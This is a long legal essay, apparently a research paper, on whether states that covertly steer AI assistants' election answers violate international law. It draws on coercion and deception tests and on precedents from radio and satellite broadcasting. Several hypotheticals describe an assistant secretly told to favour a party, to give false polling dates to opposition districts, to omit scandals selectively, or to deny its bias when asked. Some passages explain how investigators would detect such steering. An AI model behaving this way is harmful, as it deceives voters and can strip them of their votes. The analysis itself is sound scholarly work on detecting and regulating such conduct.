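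Lipovský argues convincingly that coercion can be indirect, but he doesn't explain how persuasion takes control away from anyone. A state that backs rebels also acts indirectly, but the rebels seize territory by force. A voter who changes her mind after reading an AI assistant's answer still controls her vote, and it still counts toward the result. Changing the result can't be enough to make persuasion coercive, because then a popular foreign leader whose endorsement decided a close race would have coerced the country.

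The scale of an influence campaign doesn't make it coercive. The legal scholar Jens Ohlin argues that coercion depends on the method a state uses, and Lipovský answers that Germany looks to scale and effects. But scale can measure a state's loss of control only if the conduct removes some control. Persuading a million people has more influence than persuading one, but it is no more coercive. Lipovský also argues that hiding the foreign source makes a campaign coercive, but this is an argument about deception.

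Most governments that address the point also distinguish persuasion from coercion. Canada distinguishes coercion from criticism, persuasion and propaganda, and Denmark and Norway make similar distinctions. The Czech position is especially awkward for Lipovský, because the Czech government accepts that a state can lose control indirectly but still excludes "mere influencing, criticism or persuasion". Iran is the clearest exception. Its armed forces declared in 2020 that "engineering the public opinions on the eve of the elections" may be intervention, and gave mass messages to voters as another example. Italy considers the manipulation of voting behaviour a subject for further study.

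Under Norway's position, hacking confidential information and releasing it to unduly influence an election counts as intervention, even though the operation works by changing voters' minds. But Lipovský suggests that the Norwegian government may have been thinking of the hacking itself, which would make the example less useful in a case against an assistant that hasn't hacked anything.

The line between persuasion and control is not always clear. Someone who asks an assistant whom to vote for and follows the answer without thinking lets it make much of the decision, though she can regain control by asking somebody else. The claim that voters have lost control would be more plausible if one foreign assistant were their only realistic source of political information. That is far from the situation in the Netherlands, where most people didn't expect to ask an AI tool for advice.

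An assistant comes closest to vote tampering when it gives practical information about voting. In the American audit, Muse Spark gave a date for election day that was too late. Suppose officials ordered an assistant to make the same error deliberately, and only for users in districts where the opposition is strong. Users who relied on that date would find the polling stations closed and lose their votes, whatever they thought of the parties. New Zealand's example of an operation that "deprives a significant part of the electorate of the ability to vote" seems to cover this. Germany's example is broader, since it includes dissuading large groups of citizens from voting.

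The operation would use a false date, but the harm would be the lost votes, so even a lawyer who denies that lying is coercive could call it coercive. The complaining government would still have to produce evidence of the order and show that a significant number of people were at risk.

Leaving out a party is a weaker case. If an assistant never mentions a small Dutch local party, some voters may not think of it, but its name is still on the ballot and they remain free to choose it. An order to leave the party out would be unfair to it and would probably influence the election, but the order would be difficult to call intervention under the control model.

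### Whether the rule needs coercion at all

Much of this difficulty would disappear if the rule didn't require coercion. Some critics of the Court's formula argue that states never meant the rule to require it. American states first wrote the non-intervention rule into a treaty at Montevideo in 1933, and repeated it in a protocol in 1936 and in the Charter of the Organization of American States in 1948. The Montevideo treaty denies every state the right to intervene in another's internal or external affairs, without mentioning coercion. The 1948 Charter does forbid coercive economic and political measures, but in an article separate from its general ban on intervention.

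The 1970 Declaration has a similar structure. One paragraph condemns armed intervention and "all other forms of interference", and the next forbids states to coerce one another. If coercion were essential to intervention, the drafters would hardly have needed a separate sentence to ban it. On this reading, the Court defined all intervention by one kind of it. The critics add that the negotiations do not support the definitions of coercion that governments have recently adopted for cyber operations.

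Some states have also described the non-intervention rule without using the word "coercion". China's 2021 statement forbids intervention in other states' "rights to survival, security and development in cyberspace". France's 2019 position refers to interference that causes or may cause harm to its political, economic, social or cultural system. In *The New Chinese Doctrine of Non-Intervention*, Seppänen and Smith (2025) argue that lawyers shouldn't dismiss China's frequent complaints of Western interference as cynical misuse of the rule, because China is promoting its own doctrine.

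The historical argument gives good reason to doubt that the Court described the drafters' intentions correctly. It is a weaker guide to the law today, because custom can change. Most of the governments that have explained the rule in recent years name coercion as an element, often citing the Court, and none has openly proposed dropping it.

Dropping coercion would also leave the rule without an obvious limit. Townley, in *Intervention's Idiosyncrasies*, traces the rule's negotiating history and observes that people now tend to portray it as either so strict that it forbids common tools such as sanctions or so vague that it means nothing. Without some replacement for coercion, it would be hard to keep the rule from being too strict or too vague.

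One proposal that grew out of the historical criticism keeps the coercion requirement but defines a coercive act as one that exerts pressure comparable in scale and effects to an unlawful threat or use of force. An assistant's political answers would almost certainly not meet that definition, so a target state that relied on the drafting history to avoid the Court's test might face one that is harder to meet.

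### Sovereignty as a separate claim

A target state that can't prove coercion might argue that the home state violated its sovereignty, but governments disagree about whether such a violation is unlawful in itself when it happens in cyberspace. Britain regards sovereignty as a general concept that creates no ban on cyber conduct beyond the non-intervention rule. Most other governments that have taken a position treat it as a separate rule, which a state can break without coercing anyone. Thailand holds that a state breaks it by causing harmful effects on computer systems in another state's territory, whereas New Zealand requires the harmful effects there to be significant and accepts that some unauthorised intrusions are lawful. The United States has been more cautious. The State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, said in 2016 that remote cyber operations involving devices in another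 state were not a "per se violation of international law" (Visek, 2024, in *International Law and Cyberspace*). The dispute may matter less for assistants than for hackers, because an assistant doesn't break into anything and the voter starts the conversation. The target state would do better to invoke the part of sovereignty that protects governmental functions. These don't include advising people which party to support, but they do include running an election, and an order to send voters to the polls on the wrong day would interfere with that directly.

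## Applying the deception test

Most slanted political answers from an assistant are not coercive, because voters are free to disbelieve them. Some lawyers argue that deception should also count as intervention, because a voter who relies on a lie has not chosen freely if someone else controlled what she believed her options were. The deception test would cover influence that is covert or knowingly false. It is still a proposal, and its supporters disagree about whether the problem is the lie or the secrecy.

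National law gives some support to treating deception as coercion. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, describes a paper arguing that legal systems often punish deception directly, as fraud, or accept it as a substitute for the force that a crime would otherwise require. Under American federal law, for instance, someone who lures a person away by a trick and holds them can be guilty of kidnapping. But legislatures had to write those rules, and they usually made fraud a separate offence instead of calling it robbery. International law has no such separate rule against one state deceiving another's voters, so lawyers have to argue that deception is a form of coercion or base the claim on another right.

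### Wheatley's argument that a lie can coerce

Steven Wheatley, a professor of international law at Lancaster University, argues that deception can be a form of coercion. In *Foreign Interference in Elections under the Non-intervention Principle* (2020), he describes coercion in three steps. A foreign power wants to be certain that the target state will do something. It then uses a threat, force or "coercive manipulation" of the target's decision-making, and the target does what the foreign power wanted. On this account, false news is coercive if it is designed to make the electorate vote differently.

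Wheatley (2025), in *How to protect UK general elections from AI generated disinformation*, reduces the argument to two questions:

1. Did the sender intend to deceive the audience into believing something false?
2. Would a reasonable observer conclude that the sender meant to leave the audience without a meaningful choice about what to think, and therefore what to do?

If both answers are yes, the operation breaches the non-intervention rule. Wheatley concludes that state operations using AI-generated disinformation are generally unlawful, while those that publish true information are not. He also says the law is unclear and asks the British government to clarify its position.

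The second question is harder to satisfy than his conclusion suggests. Suppose American officials had Gemini tell Hungarian pensioners that Tisza would abolish their extra monthly payments, which the officials knew was false. The officials plainly meant to deceive. But a pensioner could still read Tisza's programme, watch the news or ask her daughter, so a reasonable observer might well conclude that the officials only hoped to change her mind. Under this test, AI disinformation is "generally" unlawful only if most of it is intended to leave people no real choice.

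Reimann (2023), in *Foreign Electoral Interference*, objects that people can resist deception, whereas coercion implies they can't. Voters in most democracies have other sources of information, and nobody makes them rely on a bad one. He would accept that false information was coercive if it dominated public debate, for example because reliable news was scarce or too expensive, or because the false information spread too close to the vote for anyone to correct it. He also mentions a foreign state that convincingly imitates reliable sources and drowns out the rest. An assistant might have an advantage here over a network of fake accounts, since many of its users already consider it reliable.

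Domestic politicians lie too. GZERO Media's *What do we mean by "election interference"?* says that activists on both sides are always bending or even breaking the truth, and that an election in which everyone votes on perfectly checked facts is a fantasy. This is a serious problem for Wheatley, because we normally accept that voters chose freely after a campaign full of domestic half-truths. If voters are still free after hearing a local candidate's lie, they should be just as free after hearing the same lie from a foreign government. A rule that condemns only the foreign lie therefore has to be justified by who is speaking.

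### The argument from self-determination

Jens Ohlin (2017) offers such a reason in *Did Russian Cyber Interference in the 2016 Election Violate International Law?*, which considers the Russian operation that released hacked Democratic Party emails and spread false stories. He struggles to find coercion in the operation because it is unclear what Russia threatened and whether it threatened the voters or Hillary Clinton. He thinks the victim was the American people, not the American state, and that Russia violated their right of self-determination, the right of a people to decide their own political future. An election expresses the will of a people, and in his view Russia substituted its own will for theirs.

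Ohlin answers several objections. Lawyers mostly invoke self-determination when a people wants to create a state, but he replies that a people doesn't lose the right once it has one. The United States has meddled in foreign elections too, but he replies that frequent violations don't abolish a rule. The hardest objection is that the election result is the only evidence of what the people wanted, and that result is in dispute. Ohlin suggests asking how the election would have gone without the interference. That question is nearly impossible to answer for an AI assistant, because the assistant's likely effect is too small to detect in the results.

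Ohlin's later work, *A Roadmap for Fighting Election Interference* (2021), avoids this difficulty. He sees nothing wrong with foreign officials openly supporting a candidate, but argues that their support violates self-determination when they give it "systematically, surreptitiously, and covertly". He judges an operation's danger by the disruption it could cause, whether or not it changed the result. His test also doesn't require anyone to decide which political claims are true, because it depends on the foreign source.

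Philipp Rothkirch, in Völkerrechtsblog's *Foreign Election Interference* (2022), looks for the rule in treaties. The UN's 1966 covenants on civil and political rights and on economic, social and cultural rights both open with an article giving all peoples the right to "freely determine their political status". A treaty binds the states that joined it, so Rothkirch doesn't need the broad agreement among governments that customary law requires. The civil and political covenant limits a state's other duties to people within its territory or jurisdiction, but the opening article doesn't contain that limit, so he argues that it protects voters abroad. He interprets "freely" in light of the right to vote, and concludes that a foreign state violates the article when its disinformation prevents voters from forming opinions independently.

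This argument applies differently to the two main home states. Of the two covenants, the United States has ratified only the one on civil and political rights, and China only the one on economic, social and cultural rights. Both covenants contain the article on self-determination, so both states have accepted it. But only the civil and political covenant contains the right to vote, so Rothkirch's interpretation of "freely" is weaker against China.

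Reimann doubts that self-determination lowers the threshold. The International Court of Justice also described intervention as coercion over choices that must remain free, and he sees no sign that "free" means something different in the covenants. If he is right, a claim that fails for lack of coercion also fails under self-determination. Rothkirch can reply that the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the civil and political covenant, objects to manipulation of voters as well as force. The Committee's interpretations carry weight but don't bind states. The Committee also rejects complaints that peoples bring on their own behalf, so the target state would probably have to bring the case itself.

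A deeper disagreement is over whether foreigners should influence elections at all. Ohlin argues in his book that countries must prohibit outsiders from participating in elections. The Volokh Conspiracy, an American legal blog, replies to this kind of argument that an idea's origin has no bearing on its validity, and that the United States itself was founded on ideas developed largely in Europe. A Hungarian may get better advice from an American assistant than from her local newspaper. Ohlin's objection is much stronger when a foreign state hides its involvement, because the voter then can't decide for herself how much the advice's foreign origin matters.

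### A ban on covert deception

In a 2020 commentary for the American think tank CNAS, *Protecting Election Integrity by Prohibiting Deception and Disenfranchisement*, the legal scholar Chimène Keitner proposes a ban on deceptive attempts to influence foreign elections. The ban would forbid Russia, for example, from creating fake American social media users to spread divisive messages before an American election. Governments could still openly try to persuade foreign publics, which is a normal part of diplomacy. Keitner bases the ban on the non-intervention rule but says states still need to adopt the ban.

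Lipovský explains why secrecy might matter legally. Voters who know that a message comes from a foreign government can allow for that government's interest in the result, but they may take the message as an honest contribution to the debate if it seems to come from a fellow citizen. He quotes Michael Schmitt, who co-edited the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, as saying that the hidden source left American voters unable to "fairly evaluate the information". Lipovský concludes that deception brings an operation closer to coercion, but admits that states have not yet confirmed this.

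A ban that also covered false statements would need someone to decide what is false. "Tisza would raise taxes" is a forecast until Tisza has governed, and people could argue for years about whether Fidesz ruined the economy. Even when a claim is plainly factual, usually no court has the power to settle a dispute between the two states quickly. The target state would make the first judgement itself, and might take countermeasures based on it. A government that a foreign assistant accuses of corruption has a strong incentive to call the accusation false, even if it is true. Reimann observes that many recent national bans on "fake news" were adopted for questionable reasons and are prone to abuse.

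The danger of censorship is a good reason to keep the test narrow. It could cover only specific factual claims that officials knew were false, or a government role that they deliberately concealed. The complaining government would have to prove one or the other. This would miss much misleading political speech, but it would prevent a government from using the rule against every foreign criticism it disliked.

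### What governments have said about disinformation

*Disinformation Online and the Principle of Non-Intervention* (Czepulonis, 2025) collects government statements on the subject. Few of the statements clearly cover lies whose only effect is to change how people vote.

| Government | What it says can be intervention | Does this cover lies that only change votes? |
|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica (2023) | Campaigns "seeking to mislead the electorate about the vote itself, candidates, electoral polls or results" | Yes |
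| Iran (2020) | Manipulating public opinion just before an election | Yes, and possibly true messages too |
| Austria (2024) | Large-scale disinformation "to compel another state to involuntarily change its behaviour" | Unclear |
| Poland (2022) | "a wide-scale and targeted disinformation campaign", particularly if it causes civil unrest | Possibly |
| Germany (2021) | Disinformation that incites "violent political upheaval, riots and/or civil strife" and significantly impedes an election | Probably not |
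| New Zealand (2020) | "a prolonged and coordinated cyber disinformation operation" that significantly undermines public health work in a pandemic | Does not say |

Austria gives the example of a government that resigns after another state spreads disinformation about its corruption. The same campaign with true allegations might also bring down the government, so the deception test depends heavily on who decides what is false. The African Union refers more generally to states that use instruments of information to intervene, and Czepulonis takes these instruments to include disinformation.

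Canada, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Norway and Sweden don't mention disinformation. They also leave it out when they list conduct that is not intervention, which Czepulonis finds notable, but this is weak evidence that they consider it unlawful. Benincasa (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Disinformation and International Law*, even reads the positions of Canada and Finland to mean that disinformation cannot be coercive. He reports that Britain thinks covert operations to interfere in elections could be coercive in some cases, which is closer to a test of secrecy than of falsehood. Rothkirch finds that most governments, including those of Australia, Israel and the United States, cite only altered vote counts or disrupted elections as examples.

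Governments' behaviour offers even less support. Benincasa wrote in 2023 that no state had ever directly alleged a breach of international law over a disinformation operation. In 1989 the UN General Assembly voted by 113 to 23, with 11 abstentions, to declare attempts to sway elections incompatible with its 1970 Declaration. That resolution went further than the deception test because it also covered open attempts to sway an election. Later versions, up to 2005, won less support. Legal experts have become more cautious too. Reimann points out that the first *Tallinn Manual* gave spreading false news as an example of intervention, but the second edition left it out.

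### Mistakes and deliberate falsehoods

If states adopted the deception test, they would have to apply it to the people who control the assistant, because they couldn't tell from a false statement by the assistant alone whether anyone had ordered it.

An honest mistake does not meet the deception test. Czepulonis treats intent as the difference between disinformation and misinformation, which is false information that people pass on without meaning to deceive. Investigators would have good evidence of a mistake if the error harmed supporters of every party, if rival assistants made it too, or if its source was traceable to an old web page. In the American audit, for example, five models from five companies gave the same outdated Arizona deadline, so a plot seems unlikely. The developer's records should also show no instruction or training example that encouraged the error.

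If an assistant mistakenly gives Hungarians a false claim about Tisza, and officials learn of the error and order the developer not to correct it, the falsehood is deliberate from then on. Earlier answers remain mistakes. Investigators would need both the message that told the officials about the error and the order to leave it in place.

An order that makes false answers likely without requesting any is harder to judge. In British experiments, models told to persuade people with facts made more false claims than models with other instructions. Officials who knew this could get false claims just by ordering a persuasive assistant. They might truthfully answer Wheatley's first question by saying they never meant anyone to believe a falsehood. Rothkirch cites international experts on free expression who say states may not spread "knowingly or recklessly false statements". Recklessness is a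 better standard for this case, because otherwise officials could escape responsibility by not reading the answers. But it shouldn't cover every developer that knows its model sometimes makes mistakes, or no one could offer an assistant.

A deliberate lie is easiest to prove when somebody wrote it into the assistant's hidden instructions. These instructions are in ordinary language, and a company's records may show who added a line, when, and for users in which country. A line telling the assistant to say that Tisza will abolish the pensioners' payments proves that the claim was no accident, but not that the line's author knew it was false. To prove that, the complaining government would need other evidence, such as an earlier memo in which officials accept that Tisza has no such plan.

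If the developer trained the lie into the model, the evidence may be spread over thousands of training examples. Investigators would look for sample answers that contain the claim and for instructions for raters to prefer it. They could also put the same questions to saved versions of the model from before and after a round of training. If only the later version repeats the lie, that round probably introduced it, and investigators would know which records to examine.

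With this evidence, a deliberate lie would meet a test based on knowingly false influence. It might still fail Wheatley's second question if voters could easily check the claim, and Reimann would call it coercive only if it dominated the available information. A lie told on the last evening of a campaign would be more likely to meet both standards than one told a year earlier.

### Selective facts and hidden instructions

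An assistant can also mislead people without saying anything false. Suppose officials order it to mention every scandal involving Tisza and none involving Fidesz. Researchers could detect this by listing well-documented scandals in advance and counting how often the assistant mentions each one. They would need to account for how serious each scandal was, because worse scandals deserve more attention. They could then check the assistant's instructions or rating guide to see whether anyone had intended the difference.

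Wheatley regards publishing true information as lawful. Reimann quotes him making an exception for a foreign power that floods a country with a single political narrative and drowns out all others. One assistant among many sources would rarely do that. Reimann also cites Björnstjern Baade, who holds that presenting true facts in a slanted way is not intervention.

Czepulonis, however, uses definitions of disinformation that include facts arranged to lead people to false conclusions. That makes sense in some cases, such as when an assistant tells a voter that prosecutors charged a candidate with fraud and leaves out that a court acquitted her. Each word is true, but the voter will probably believe something false, and officials who ordered that omission meant to deceive. But someone who reads only about a party's successes has an incomplete picture without necessarily believing anything false.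 Every short answer leaves something out, so if all selection counted as deception, every assistant would fail the test.

A test based on falsehood therefore misses much effective persuasion. In the election experiments, models persuaded people mainly by making factual claims, most of them accurate. A government that wanted to sway foreign voters would have good reason to use carefully chosen truths, which only a test based on secrecy would cover.

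When foreign officials instruct an assistant to favour one side but the assistant says nothing false, the complaint rests entirely on secrecy. Hidden instructions alone prove little, because companies use them for ordinary purposes such as tone and safety. The complaining government would need to show that the instruction favoured a party, that foreign officials were behind it and that they concealed their role. An email from a ministry to the developer would be much better evidence than the wording of the instruction.

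Auditing an assistant before and after a suspected change could help show when the change took effect. Suppose researchers ask an assistant the same question 200 times in one week, using a profile that fits Tisza, and repeat this two weeks later. The share of answers that put Tisza first falls from 60% to 35%, which is far too large to be chance. Over the same period, a rival assistant's share falls from 58% to 54%. News coverage might explain about 4 of the 25 points, leaving 21 that probably come from a change to the first assistant. A routine update could still be responsible, but that would be much harder to believe if the drop affected only users in Hungary and disappeared the day after the election.

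The hidden instruction is lawful under Wheatley's test as long as it creates no false belief about the parties, but it would probably be unlawful under Keitner's proposal and Lipovský's reasoning. Ohlin's argument is harder to apply, because much of it concerns foreigners who pretend to be locals, and most people know that ChatGPT is American. He recommends labelling foreign posts on social media, but labelling ChatGPT "American" would give a Hungarian user no new information. She doesn't know that American officials chose which party it would favour, so she can't allow for their motives.

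### Does a claim of neutrality make it worse?

Claiming to be neutral usually strengthens the case that users were deceived, because the developer is then lying as well as keeping a secret. If it advertises an assistant as politically neutral while following an order to favour Fidesz, it tells users something false about the advice itself. Wheatley's first question may then be easy to answer even if everything the assistant says about the parties is true. The claim probably also makes the advice more effective, since people in the experiment who thought ChatGPT was biased found it less persuasive.

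But officials aren't necessarily responsible for the claim. A company may have promised neutrality years before officials contacted it, and its marketing staff may not know about the order. The case against the officials is stronger if they asked the company to keep making the promise. The most damaging evidence would be an instruction for the assistant to favour one party and deny it when users ask. An instruction only to keep its instructions confidential is much weaker evidence, since a company may have commercial reasons for that.

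A vague promise to be balanced also differs from a specific denial. No assistant describes every party in a way that all of that party's supporters would accept, so a developer can honestly aim for neutrality and miss, and a small, accidental skew doesn't make its advertising a lie. An assistant that never claims to be neutral can still deceive people if they reasonably assume that it is serving them and not a government.

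Disclosure would remove most of the problem. If the assistant said, before giving its advice, that the American government had told it to favour Fidesz, the user could treat the advice as an endorsement. Czepulonis thinks even false claims about candidates are arguably not coercive when a foreign state makes them openly, because voters can suspect its motives. That reasoning shouldn't extend to false polling dates or places, which Keitner's proposal also forbids. A voter who knows which government supplied a date may still not think to doubt it, and she can lose her vote by believing it.

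## Comparing the assistant with cross-border broadcasting

In the 1930s, radio let governments speak directly to foreign voters on a large scale, in the voters' own languages. Satellite television followed. Governments in the receiving countries protested, jammed signals and negotiated treaties, which required them to explain what they thought the law allowed. They have done little of this for AI assistants so far, so broadcasting is the closest precedent.

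Past state practice matters here because the rule gives little guidance. Damrosch (1989), in *Politics Across Borders*, observes that governments and scholars treat the ban on interfering in another country's politics almost as an article of faith but poorly understand how it applies when nobody uses force. Older writers often counted only "dictatorial interference" involving force as intervention. During the twentieth century, others also included economic pressure and propaganda.

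### A treaty against hostile radio

The League of Nations' *International Convention Concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (1936) was the first peacetime agreement on the subject, according to Smulders (2026), in *International law and the challenge of disinformation*. Radio let a government talk to another country's people over the heads of their rulers, and the older friendship treaties between pairs of states could not contain that. As the League of Nations text sets out, members promised to keep stations on their territory from broadcasting:

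- anything that incited people to acts "incompatible with the internal order or the security" of a member's territory;
- incitement to war against another member;
- statements likely to harm international understanding, if the people responsible knew or ought to have known that they were incorrect.

Members also had to ensure that such incorrect statements were corrected as soon as possible, even if the error was discovered only after the broadcast.

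These duties go further than the deception test, which would cover only covert or knowingly false influence. A careless broadcaster could put its government in breach, and so could a truthful one. Eytalis (2012) points out in *International Law and the Intentional Harmful Interference with Communication Satellites* that the ban on incitement doesn't require the broadcast to be false. Members also had to write suitable conditions into the charters and licences of independent stations. A state could therefore break the treaty by failing to regulate a private company, even if the company's words weren't attributed to the state.

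The treaty lacked important members. Representatives of 28 states signed it, but Germany, Japan and the United States did not. *Influence of Radio* (1936), in New Zealand's Poverty Bay Herald, reported that Italy took a prominent part in the negotiations and then withdrew from the conference. In July 1937 a British MP asked whether the treaty would stop Britain from answering propaganda from countries that had not joined, according to Hansard (1937).

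The treaty came into force in 1938 and then attracted little attention until the 1980s. The Soviet Union joined in 1983, and Hungary, Czechoslovakia and East Germany followed. Gillich's *Media Coverage and State Propaganda in Armed Conflicts* attributes the Soviet decision to the government's wish for a better legal position against Western stations. But all four countries refused to let a court or arbitrator settle disputes without their consent. Between 1982 and 1985 the Netherlands, France, Australia and Britain left. France explained that its new broadcasting law did not seem compatible with the treaty. The treaty is still in force, but Gillich finds that it has had limited practical effect.

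Hungary is a member of the treaty but could not use it to complain about Gemini, because the United States never joined. China never joined either. It is also doubtful that "broadcasting" could include a chatbot's private reply.

### Radio Free Europe and the jammers

The Soviet Union also jammed foreign radio by transmitting noise on the same frequency. *Rwandan Genocide and the International Law of Radio Jamming* (1997) dates Soviet jamming of American and British broadcasts to 1948 and puts the number of jamming stations a year later at about a thousand. Radio Free Europe, an American-run station for Eastern Europe, went on air in 1950, and its sister station for the Soviet Union, Radio Liberty, began soon afterwards. Both gave listeners news about their own countries that the censored local stations left out.

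In September 1983, for example, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and killed all 269 people on board. The two stations reported it within an hour. The Soviet news services didn't mention it, and the government tried to jam the reports.

Schenone's *Jamming the Stations* sets out the legal arguments for and against jamming foreign broadcasts. Governments that jammed claimed a sovereign right to control what information reached their citizens, and called the broadcasts propaganda. They also said that some broadcasts violated the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which the states of Europe and North America promised not to intervene in one another's affairs. Western governments replied that a telecommunications treaty prohibited harmful interference with radio services, and that Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to receive information "regardless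 of frontiers". Schenone agrees that jamming was unlawful but considers the law inadequate, because the treaty had no effective sanctions and nobody had defined how far the right to information went.

Eytalis draws a different conclusion from the same history. He argues that custom came to allow a state to broadcast into another without permission, and to allow the receiving state to jam the signal within its own territory. The freedom to broadcast doesn't cover illegal propaganda, pirate stations or signals that disrupt existing frequencies. Belgium and Spain had claimed a similar right to jam in 1936, when they signed the broadcasting treaty but reserved whatever right they had to stop improper foreign transmissions. Cuba exceeded that territorial limit in 1982, when it jammed five commercial stations in the United States, including one in Des Moines that gave farmers their morning weather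 report.

If Eytalis is right, a home state may legally let its companies offer assistants abroad, and a target state may legally block them. But his evidence is less firm than his rule. He says governments tolerated foreign radio because they had their own transmitters and wanted to keep using them. That is a reason of self-interest, and a practice becomes customary law only if states follow it for legal reasons.

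Radio Free Europe is also an awkward example of open persuasion. Schenone cites evidence that both stations had connections with the CIA, including a former officer's description of them as "grey" propaganda, whose makers did not acknowledge the American government as its source. Listeners in Budapest knew that the broadcasts came from the West but not necessarily who was behind them. But hidden sponsorship can't have been the original Soviet objection, because Soviet jamming started two years before Radio Free Europe did. The Soviet government also objected to stations that openly represented other governments.

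### Satellite television and prior consent

By the 1970s satellites could send television straight to foreign homes, and governments that had tolerated foreign shortwave radio were more worried about television. The Soviet Union wanted strict control and the receiving state's consent in advance. Many former colonies feared that a few rich countries would dominate their culture and news. The United States argued for the free flow of information and opposed any requirement of agreement, offering consultation instead. Canada and Sweden proposed requiring the receiving state's consent and also letting that state take part in the service.

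In 1972 UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, adopted a declaration that called for prior agreements, but by only 55 votes to 7, with 22 abstentions. The UN General Assembly's *Principles Governing the Use by States of Artificial Earth Satellites* (1982) state that satellite television should respect both the non-intervention rule and everyone's right to seek and receive information. A state that plans a service for another country must notify that country, consult it on request and start the service only "on the basis of agreements and/or arrangements". Signals that unavoidably spill over a border fall under telecommunications rules instead.

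The American delegate had warned a UN General Assembly committee that adopting principles on satellite television by majority vote would be a "grave mistake", and Finland also urged the General Assembly to proceed by consensus. The committee approved three other drafts on outer space without a vote but had to vote on the satellite television draft, according to the record of the General Assembly's *100th Plenary Meeting* (1982). The General Assembly then adopted the principles by 107 votes to 13, with 13 abstentions. *Das Satellitendirektfernsehen und die Vereinten Nationen* (1984) notes that Western states voted against them.

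Those 107 votes are the best evidence that many governments thought even open broadcasting needed permission, but they are not enough to prove a rule of customary law. The United States had accepted the 1970 Declaration but voted against these principles. According to Eytalis, the states that opposed the principles or abstained controlled most communications satellites. Tens of thousands of satellite programmes now cross borders, and most governments let them in without signing an agreement for each service.

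Under the principles, states should bear responsibility for satellite television "carried out by them or under their jurisdiction", which includes broadcasts by private companies. A similar rule for assistants would make the United States answerable for ChatGPT even without proof that officials had influenced it. States have not adopted such a rule, and the principles' exception for signals that spill over a border would be difficult to apply to assistants. A company that sells subscriptions to Hungarians has plainly done more than let a signal spill over, but it may never have designed anything specifically for Hungary.

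### Europe's ban on RT and Sputnik

During the Cold War, it was mainly Western stations that tried to influence opinion in socialist states. Gillich notes that the positions have since reversed, with Western governments now invoking non-intervention to keep Russian messages out. In the clearest case, the Council of the European Union adopted Regulation 2022/350 on 1 March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine. The regulation banned companies in the Union from carrying the Russian state outlet Sputnik and several channels of the state television network RT by cable, satellite or internet.

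The Council accused Russia of a systematic campaign to distort facts, which had repeatedly targeted European political parties, especially around elections. It said that the Russian leadership controlled the outlets and that their propaganda threatened public order and security in the Union. Its legal basis was the Union's power to impose sanctions.

RT's French channel argued that the Council had no such power over broadcasters and that the ban violated the channel's freedom of expression. The EU's General Court rejected both arguments in *RT France v Council* on 27 July 2022. The judges accepted that the ban restricted free expression but found the restriction justified because the Russian state controlled the channel, its programmes had supported the invasion, and the ban was temporary. They also thought a warning banner or a ban on particular content would have been less effective.

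The ruling offers only limited help to a government that wants to block an assistant over its election advice. The judges relied partly on a human rights treaty that requires states to prohibit propaganda for war, and a recommendation to vote for Fidesz is not war propaganda. They also did not hold that Russia had broken the non-intervention rule, and did not need to, because the question was what the Union could do on its own territory under its own law. Letrone (2022), in *The question of the legality of foreign disinformation campaigns*, argues that only the most blatant foreign influence may breach international law, and that national law often sets a lower threshold. A ban can therefore be lawful even if the broadcasts did not breach international law.

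### Open endorsements and hidden money

Politicians no longer need a radio station to reach foreign voters. Within two days in September 2024, the American government brought charges over alleged secret Russian funding and rebuked an open Russian endorsement. The Justice Department charged two RT employees with conspiring to launder money and to break the American law on foreign agents. It alleged that they had secretly channelled nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that published videos by American political commentators. The next day Vladimir Putin said, apparently in jest, that Russia would support Kamala Harris for the American presidency, and a White House spokesman replied that he should stop talking about American elections.

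Germany's response to an open intervention in its campaign was also political. Nine days before the February 2025 election, the American vice-president, JD Vance, used a speech in Munich to criticise German parties for refusing to work with the far right, and he met the leader of the far-right AfD. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called this inappropriate among friends and allies and said that Germans would decide the future of their own democracy, but he did not accuse the United States of breaking international law.

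Endorsements are harder to excuse when they come with a threat. Before Argentina's midterm elections in October 2025, Donald Trump backed President Javier Milei and said that the United States would not be generous to Argentina if Milei lost. The following month he endorsed Nasry Asfura for president of Honduras and warned that American money would stop if anyone else won. The Honduran president, Xiomara Castro, condemned this as interference. Milei's government benefited from Trump's support, so it had no reason to complain. A state's silence is therefore weak evidence that it considers something lawful. The complaint about Honduras also concerns more than persuasion, because telling voters that their country will lose money if another candidate wins is close to extortion.

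Diplomats do have a legal duty to stay out of campaigns. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations (1961) forbids them to interfere in the host state's internal affairs, and Damrosch notes that the drafters had political campaigns in mind. An ambassador who campaigns for a party risks expulsion. This special duty would add little if everybody already thought that the general rule banned foreign endorsements. It doesn't apply to a president speaking from their own country or to a chatbot.

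Covert support has also been common, but governments rarely defend it. Damrosch cites a congressional report that put secret American funding of Italian elections at $65 million between 1948 and 1968. South Africa's government secretly spent hundreds of thousands of dollars in the 1970s to help defeat two American senators who opposed its interests.

States have mostly tolerated open persuasion, although they often resented it and sometimes blocked it. They have raised legal objections to incitement, and Smulders traces the ban on stirring up revolt abroad to the French Revolution. They have also taken legal action against covert operations, but much of that action, like the RT charges, was brought under national law, so it is weaker evidence of an international prohibition.

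### How an assistant differs from a station

Ownership is the biggest difference, and it favours the assistant. The Russian state controls RT, whereas private companies run ChatGPT and Gemini, so a government that complains about their answers must first prove that the answers are attributable to a state. The broadcasting treaty of 1936 and the satellite principles of 1982 made governments responsible for private stations, so a duty to regulate private assistants would have some precedent. But the two most important home states never joined the treaty, and the principles are not binding.

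Voters' knowledge of the **source** matters only if a state is involved. RT's viewers see its logo and can find out who pays for it. ChatGPT's users also see a name, which is accurate as long as OpenAI decides what the assistant says. If officials secretly dictated its answers, the name would mislead users, much as the Tennessee company's videos misled viewers about who funded them. A secretly directed assistant is therefore closer to a covert operation than to a foreign station, and states' tolerance of open broadcasting wouldn't protect it.

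Cross-border broadcasters made claims to neutrality similar to an AI assistant's. Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty had written policies on accuracy and objectivity, and Voice of America, the official American station, presented itself as a reliable source of news. But listeners could expect an American station to have an American point of view, while people are less likely to expect a national point of view from an assistant they also use for tasks like fixing spreadsheets. The assistant's claim to neutrality strengthens the case for foreign interference if a government is behind its answers, and otherwise makes little difference.

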